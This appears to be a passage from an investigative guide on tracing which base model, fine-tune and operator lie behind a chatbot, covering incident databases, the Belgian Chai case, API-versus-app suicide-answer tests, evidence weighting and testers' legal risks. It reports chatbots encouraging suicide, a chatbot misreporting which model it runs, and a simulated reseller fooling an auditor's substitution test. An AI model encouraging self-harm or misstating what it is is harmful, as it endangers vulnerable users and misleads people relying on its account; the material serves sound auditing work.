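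An OpenAI employee told Husk in a public reply that voice mode was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. According to Landymore, the employee explained that this model can pass difficult questions to a more powerful one but had not done so here. One employee's reply is weaker evidence than a server log but much stronger than the chatbot's own answer. Anyone who sees the clip without the reply will still be misled about which model was used.

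OpenAI still bears responsibility after the correction, because it developed both models and decided when the weaker one should pass questions to the stronger one. Husk asked why the system hadn't done so when the user kept objecting, and the employee conceded that this was a "good point". The version is crucial to a buyer comparing GPT-6 with another laboratory's model, but it matters much less to someone deciding whether to trust ChatGPT's voice mode.

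### How incident databases record the companies

Researchers and regulators often look up old incidents in databases, so an error there can outlast the news story it came from. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of the main ones, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both have separate fields for the system's developer and its deployer. AIAAIC also has fields for the system's name and technology. The AI Incident Database lacks these, so its editors have no obvious place to record that Chai's model came from GPT-J.

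*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the AI Incident Database's definitions of "developer" and "deployer". A developer is an organisation or person responsible for producing "either the parts or the whole" of the system, and a deployer is one responsible for the system when it is in use. "Deployer" in this sense is close to "operator" in this report, but it differs from "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, under which Chai would probably be a provider.

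The database's entry on the Belgian death lists Chai as both developer and deployer. EleutherAI should arguably be listed too under the database's own definition, because its model GPT-J was part of the system. The entry also calls Eliza a language model, though it was a character that ran on one. It keeps the Brussels Times headline about ChatGPT, which is reasonable for an archive but will mislead anyone who skims the list of reports.

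Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents from the database. In almost 45%, the developer and deployer were the same. In 9.4%, neither was known, and four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes (fake images or recordings), which people often share anonymously. In the remaining cases, about 46%, the database either lists a different developer and deployer or is missing one of them.

The fields are unreliable in at least 9.4% of entries, because that figure includes only entries whose editors knew that they lacked both names, not entries with a wrong or incomplete name. The Belgian entry would count as certain because both fields are filled in. If editors added EleutherAI, the incident would also no longer clearly belong among those with a single responsible company. The percentages describe the database rather than AI incidents in general, because the database depends on press coverage,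 mostly in English, and on what people submit. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the incidents.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database's editors often can't get a system's exact weights and configuration, and that some facts are lost for good, for example when nobody kept the logs. It adds that forcing companies to report incidents would not fill every gap, since the companies themselves may not know. NEDA, for example, didn't know what Cass had changed.

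One of the database's classification schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with this by marking each technical detail as "known" or "potential". An editor could mark the Belgian man's app as known and the wording of Eliza's instructions as potential, then change the second label to known if the instructions became public. But as of 2024, editors had applied the scheme to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. Adding the same labels to the developer and deployer fields would help. So would adding a date to each, since Kumma's model changed soon after PIRG's tests.

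Companies seldom supply the missing facts. The database began collecting official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports its editors had tagged as responses didn't meet its definition of one. They found none for incidents in which a third party had deployed a large technology company's language model, which is how many branded chatbots work. When companies did comment, it was often only because a journalist had asked, and they frequently blamed someone else. For example, the developer of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis pointed out that its customers could adjust the tool.

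### What the model's name leaves open about the cause

After the Belgian death, Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would not be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model, GPT-J. He said "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. His statement is fairly credible because it moved blame towards his own company. But it doesn't show that GPT-J would have given safe replies without Chai's training. EleutherAI had released GPT-J as a general text predictor, without the safety training that ChatGPT received.

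The character's instructions could also have contributed. Vice found that Chai's default character was called Eliza, but that users had created several others with the same name, so the instructions may have come from Chai or from another user, depending on which Eliza the man used. De Standaard's reporters created a new character, "Shirley", and posed as someone with depression. Shirley's replies also encouraged suicide, which makes Eliza's instructions a less likely explanation on their own. The problem probably has a cause that both characters share, such as the model's training or a lack of safeguards.

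Chai certainly lacked one safeguard, as De Standaard found that the app offered no help when suicide came up. Rialan later sent the newspaper a screenshot to show that the app had begun displaying a warning. Vice tested the app after that change and still got dangerous information from it, so the warning had not fixed the underlying behaviour.

A much larger experiment shows how far a product can change a model's behaviour while the model's name stays the same. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model every question 100 times in its public web app and 100 times through an API with no system prompt, for a total of 30,000 answers. They then counted "direct" answers, which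 give specific information instead of refusing or only pointing to a crisis line.

| Questions, by clinicians' rating of risk | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, web app |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

A direct answer can be harmless. For someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts, it might be a list of places to call, so the figures for the riskiest questions are more informative than the total. On those questions, the models answered directly about five times as often through the API as in the apps. The pattern did not hold for every company, since Gemini gave slightly more direct answers in its app (76.7%) than through its API (71.0%).

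As in earlier comparisons of apps with APIs, different model versions could explain part of the gap. Even so, an investigator who identified GPT-5.3 behind a toy or a game would not know whether to expect the product to be as cautious as ChatGPT. Cantor and colleagues expect products with their own system prompts to fall between the API and the web app, but they did not test any. A product prompted to act as a devoted friend or a flirtatious character could well do worse than the model with no system prompt.

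The most direct way to find the cause is to change one part at a time. Suppose Fern told a customer that a poisonous berry was safe to eat, and a regulator obtained all of Fern's parts and asked the same question 100 times in each of four set-ups:

| Set-up | Dangerous answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Larch alone | 2 |
| Larch with Hollis's system prompt | 4 |
| Tessel's fine-tune alone | 5 |
| Tessel's fine-tune with Hollis's system prompt | 40 |

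The prompt adds two dangerous answers to plain Larch, and the fine-tune adds three. If their effects added up, Fern would give about seven dangerous answers. The other 33 appear only when the prompt and fine-tune are combined. Perhaps Tessel trained the model to keep its answers short, which removed some warnings, and Hollis instructed it in the prompt never to sound unsure. Tessel and Hollis could each show that their own part was nearly harmless by itself.

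The regulator could also test a filter, which Fern didn't have. One that caught 95% of dangerous answers would have let through only two of the 40. Hollis could have added a filter without knowing anything about Larch or Tessel's training, so a court may care more about its absence than about the name of the base model. Northlight has the best defence of the three companies, although two dangerous answers in 100 could still be too many if it had advertised Larch as safe for advice about food.

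An outside journalist can rarely run this experiment, because it requires the private fine-tune and the hidden prompt. With only Larch's published weights, a journalist could fill in the first row and guess at the second. They could then report that plain Larch seldom gives the dangerous answer, but they couldn't tell whether to blame Tessel or Hollis.

Even a complete set of tests explains only the chatbot's answers. Whether those answers caused the harm depends on what would have happened without them, which Paeth and colleagues consider impossible to establish in some cases. The Belgian man's widow is convinced that he would have lived if he had never talked to Eliza. De Standaard also reported that he had a history of psychological difficulties, and no test of Chai's model could separate their effect from the chatbot's.

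## Combining the evidence into a finding

An investigator usually ends up with evidence of uneven quality, such as a screenshot, a label in a network recording, two or three test results and a vague statement from the operator. To turn it into a finding, the investigator judges how easily each item could be false, estimates how much the items together raise the probability that an identification is correct, and words the finding to match. It is best to do this separately for the base model, the fine-tune and the operator.

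### What it would take to fake the evidence

| Evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake | What faking it would take |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | Editing the page's text or cropping out an instruction |
| The chatbot's own answer | One line in the system prompt |
| A name in a notice, response or error message | Changing a label on the operator's server |
| Token counts | Software that runs the named model's tokenizer and reports its counts |
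| Answers to recognisable test questions | A filter that sends those questions to the genuine model |
| Answers in ordinary conversation | Sending much of the traffic to the genuine model, or costly imitation |
| Matching contracts, invoices and logs from separate companies | Several people forging documents together |
| An attested answer | Extracting a key from secure hardware |
| A cryptographic proof | Breaking the cryptography |

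Imitating the genuine model is expensive because the operator has to generate more text than it uses. Tian simulated a reseller that knew the auditor's scoring rule. For each turn, the reseller generated eight replies and sent the one that looked most like the genuine model's. Detection fell from 90% to 78%, but the reseller paid for eight times as much output. With a different scoring rule, the auditor still caught 95% of substitutions, which is a good reason to keep the rule private.

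The ranking covers only deliberate deception, not honest mistakes. The charity behind Tessa, for example, sincerely gave a wrong account of its own chatbot. Evidence that is easy to fake can also be correct, as the label in Cursor's traffic was. Weights are difficult to place in the table because, although a match between two files is hard to fake, an operator could hand over a file that its chatbot doesn't run.

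### From a test result to a probability

Suppose that one in ten services of a certain kind substitutes another model, and that one of them fails LINEUP, the test that detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. The probability that this service substitutes is

(0.10 × 0.81) / (0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.056) ≈ 62%.

The same calculation is easier to extend to further evidence when written as odds. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.81/0.056, or about 14.5. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 1.6 to 1 (62%) after one failure, and multiplying again gives 23 to 1 (96%) after a second, independent failure.

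| Prior chance of substitution | One failure | Two independent failures | Two failures, partly shared cause | One failure, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 68% | 18% | 3% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% | 71% | 24% |
| 25% | 83% | 99% | 88% | 49% |

The prior strongly affects the finding, and it is often a guess. Audits of resellers give some basis for a high prior, but nobody knows the rate for well-known consumer apps. An investigator should try several priors and publish only the conclusions that hold up under the lowest plausible one.

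The test's error rates are estimates too. Tian's intervals run from 2.5% to 9.4% for the false positive rate and from 76% to 85% for the detection rate. If the true rates are 9.4% and 76%, one failure raises a prior of 10% to only 47%.

Investigators also need to count the tests that a service passes. Someone who runs ten independent tests on an honest service, each with a 5.6% false positive rate, has a 44% chance of seeing at least one failure. Tian therefore recommends deciding in advance how long to run the audit and how to combine its results.

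A pass can also be weak evidence. When Tian's simulated reseller had a 25% chance of replacing each later turn, LINEUP detected only about 35% of cases after eight turns. At that detection rate, a pass would lower an estimated 10% chance of substitution to about 7%.

### Counting a shared cause once

Two failed tests are much weaker evidence if one innocent cause could explain both. The fourth column of the table assumes that half of the honest services that fail the first test do so for a reason that also makes them fail the second. An honest service that fails the first test would then fail the second 53% of the time, so the second failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

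Tian found that a long conversation can be a shared cause of this kind. Hidden instructions could be another. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns that treating results that share a cause as independent risks "double-counting".

Before combining two test results or documents, an investigator should list what could make an honest service produce each one. If Fern calls itself Larch and its page source also contains "Larch", both names may come from one outdated settings file. A test result and a supplier's written statement make a better pair because they tend to be wrong for different reasons.

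### Choosing the words

The Regulator's guidance has a scale for describing how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. An expert may write that the observations are "more probable" under the first explanation if the likelihood ratio is between 10 and 100, and "much more probable" if it is between 100 and 1,000. One LINEUP failure falls in the lower band. Two independent failures have a combined ratio of about 209, which falls in the higher band, but with the partly shared cause the ratio is only 22, which is still in the lower band.

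These phrases describe how strong the evidence is, not the chance that the explanation is true. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. An expert witness can leave the final judgement to the jury, but a journalist who writes "Fern runs on Larch" is making that judgement, and so needs a defensible prior as well as a good test.

A scale for published findings could look like this:

| Wording | Evidence needed |
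|---|---|
| "shows signs of using Larch" | A lead that somebody has reproduced, such as a label or a repeated self-report; add that it is unconfirmed |
| "most closely resembles Larch among the 60 models tested" | One test with known error rates on similar products |
| "probably uses Larch or a close relative" | Two results without an obvious shared cause, and a probability of at least 90% under a cautious prior |
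| "is based on Larch" | A comparison of the weights, or written confirmation from a company that worked on the model, plus a matching test |
| "runs on Larch" | Logs, attestation, or confirmation from both operator and host, for stated dates |

Investigators should avoid describing evidence as "consistent with Larch". The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts against "consistent with" when they have only one side's account, because the findings may fit another explanation equally well. It also distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact, from "None of the material was present", which may not be. Investigators should likewise write "we found no sign of a second model" rather than "Fern uses only one model".

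The guidance distinguishes three questions: where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether it was a crime. A statistical test of a chatbot can help show which model wrote its answers. Showing that Cumulo switched the model requires more evidence, and showing that it defrauded Hollis requires even more.

### Fern, from first suspicion to publication

Suppose Hollis advertises Fern as "our own AI, built from scratch", and a customer sends a reporter a screenshot in which Fern calls itself Larch. The reporter doesn't yet know about Tessel or Cumulo.

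The reporter saves the advertisement, terms and privacy policy. The company number in the terms and the app-store account both belong to Hollis, and the receipt for a paid subscription names Hollis. These records are enough for the reporter to write "Hollis operates Fern".

The customer supplies the whole conversation, which contains no instruction to say "Larch". The reporter includes Larch in a list of 20 candidates and gives the screenshot no further weight. They put the chance of "none of these" at 20% and divide the rest equally, giving each candidate 4%.

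Next, the reporter needs to know how well their tests work on gardening chatbots. A colleague builds 60 of them, 20 on Larch or its public fine-tunes and 40 on other models, and doesn't reveal which is which, because people who know the right answer are more likely to reach it. The Regulator recommends blind trials with known answers for forensic experts for the same reason.

The first test uses requests for a random choice disguised as gardening questions, such as which of ten beds to plant. It correctly identifies 18 of the 20 Larch chatbots and misidentifies one of the other 40 as Larch. The second test uses questions about obscure dates that Larch reliably gets wrong. It correctly identifies 17 of the 20 and also misidentifies one of the other 40 as Larch.

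The reporter decides on the questions and cut-offs before testing Fern on six days over two weeks in October. Three colleagues in two countries use their own accounts, including one paid account, in case Hollis treats customers differently. Tian advises collecting reference answers within the same minute, and testing fewer conversations if usage limits make that difficult. The reporter keeps every message and reply, including failed attempts, with the time, plan, country and app version. A colleague who hasn't seen the screenshot scores the transcripts.

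Fern matches Larch on both tests in every account. The likelihood ratios are 0.90/0.025 = 36 and 0.85/0.025 = 34, which together would raise the 4% prior to 98%. That figure overstates the certainty, because one mistake in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of 13%, and if both tests had that rate, the result would be about 65%. A rival model trained on Larch's answers might also pass both tests. So far, the reporter can write only that Fern "most closely resembles" Larch among the 20 candidates.

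The fine-tune is harder to establish. Fern's answers differ from plain Larch's under every prompt the reporter tries, but Hollis's real prompt could explain the difference. The reporter then finds an archived page on Tessel's website describing how the company fine-tuned Larch for "a national seed merchant". One evening, Fern shows an error message containing the word "Cumulo".

The reporter sends all four companies a summary of the findings, the dates of the tests and a week to reply, with these questions:

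- Hollis: Which models wrote Fern's answers between 5 and 18 October, including backups? Who trained them? What does "built from scratch" mean?
- Tessel: Was Hollis the seed merchant? Did you start from Larch's weights, and when did you deliver the model?
- Northlight: Do you have an agreement with Hollis or Tessel? Do you know of other models trained on Larch's answers?
- Cumulo: Did you host Fern's model on those dates, and which model file did you run?

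"Do you use Larch?" would be a worse question, because Hollis could answer no in good faith if it regards Tessel's fine-tune as a different model.

Hollis replies that Fern uses "proprietary technology" and declines to discuss suppliers. Cumulo doesn't answer. Northlight has no record of either company, which means little because anyone can download Larch. Tessel confirms in writing that it fine-tuned Larch's weights for Fern and delivered the model in March, but doesn't know whether Hollis still uses that version.

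The reporter publishes:

> Hollis operates Fern. Tessel, a contractor that adapted Northlight's model Larch, says Fern is based on Larch, and our tests between 5 and 18 October indicated the same. Tessel says it delivered its version in March, but we could not confirm that Hollis still uses that version. Hollis declined to name its suppliers.

The article leaves out Cumulo, since the error message might have come from another feature. It prints Hollis's slogan next to Tessel's statement but doesn't call the slogan a lie, because the reporter doesn't know what Hollis meant or believed.

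Two weeks later, Hollis sends server logs showing that an unrelated backup model answered for six hours on 9 October. The reporter checks whether any quoted answer came from those hours and adds a dated correction. They also ask outlets that republished the story to correct their copies, because an error can keep circulating after it is corrected, as it did in the Belgian case.

### Routes for journalists, researchers and regulators

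A journalist will usually do best to start with public records and people who worked on the product, then use tests to check the findings. Sixty test chatbots are a lot of work for one story, so a reporter might ask a university group to run that part. A reporter with only a day does better to publish a well-sourced "shows signs of" finding than to overstate one test result.

Researchers can test many services and measure error rates properly, and they can publish a useful result even if no company confirms it. If they name a company, they owe it the same chance to reply that a journalist would give. They can publish the method and raw results while keeping some test questions private for the next audit.

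A regulator that can demand records should usually do that first. Tests can help it decide which companies to question and whether their answers are plausible.

### Legal risks for outside testers

Testers in the United States must consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and contract and trespass law. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) explains that companies can ban bots and shared logins in their terms of service, then sue people who breach those terms and evade technical controls. Typing questions by hand is therefore probably safer than running a script. An investigator should read the terms of the chatbot and of every API that supplies reference answers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five large developers and found that their restrictions differed substantially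 in how strict and specific they were.

Losing an account may be a more immediate risk than a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. Bulk testing can also look like an attempt to copy a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes large volumes of crafted prompts sent through networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network of more than 20,000 accounts. Testing from a few accounts that belong to real people is less likely to cause alarm.

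In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as work on a security flaw that is designed to avoid harm. Finding out whether Fern uses Larch may not qualify. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which connects businesses with security testers, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also binds only prosecutors, and the law firm WSGR warns in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) that researchers may still face civil liability.

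Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). But the Office also concluded that jailbreak prompts, new accounts opened after a ban and ways around rate limits don't by themselves violate the section, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. Breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably still violates it, so defeating an app's protections to read its traffic is riskier than asking it questions. The next round of exemptions is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)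 lists 22 March 2027 as the last date for comments.

European researchers sometimes rely on the EU's Digital Services Act. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) argues that Article 40(12) allows researchers to breach a platform's terms when they study systemic risks. This is the research team's own interpretation. Article 40(12) also covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't help with Fern.

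Longpre and colleagues propose a voluntary safe harbour in which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules, and would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep out people who only pretend to do research, universities or non-profits could vouch for applicants. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. None of the seven leading developers the team assessed offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*.

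HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, in January 2026. A company that adopts it waives conflicting terms of service for good-faith research and promises not to sue, even if researchers bypass technical protections. The promise covers only the company's own systems, so if Hollis adopted it, Cumulo could still object to tests that reached Cumulo's machines.

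The statement also defines good-faith research as testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", mainly to improve safety or security. This may not cover a journalist's test for a deliberate switch to a cheaper model, because the switch is not unintended and the journalist may be more interested in consumer deception than in safety. Anyone planning such a test should ask the company in writing whether its policy applies, if they can do so without alerting the people who might be switching the model.
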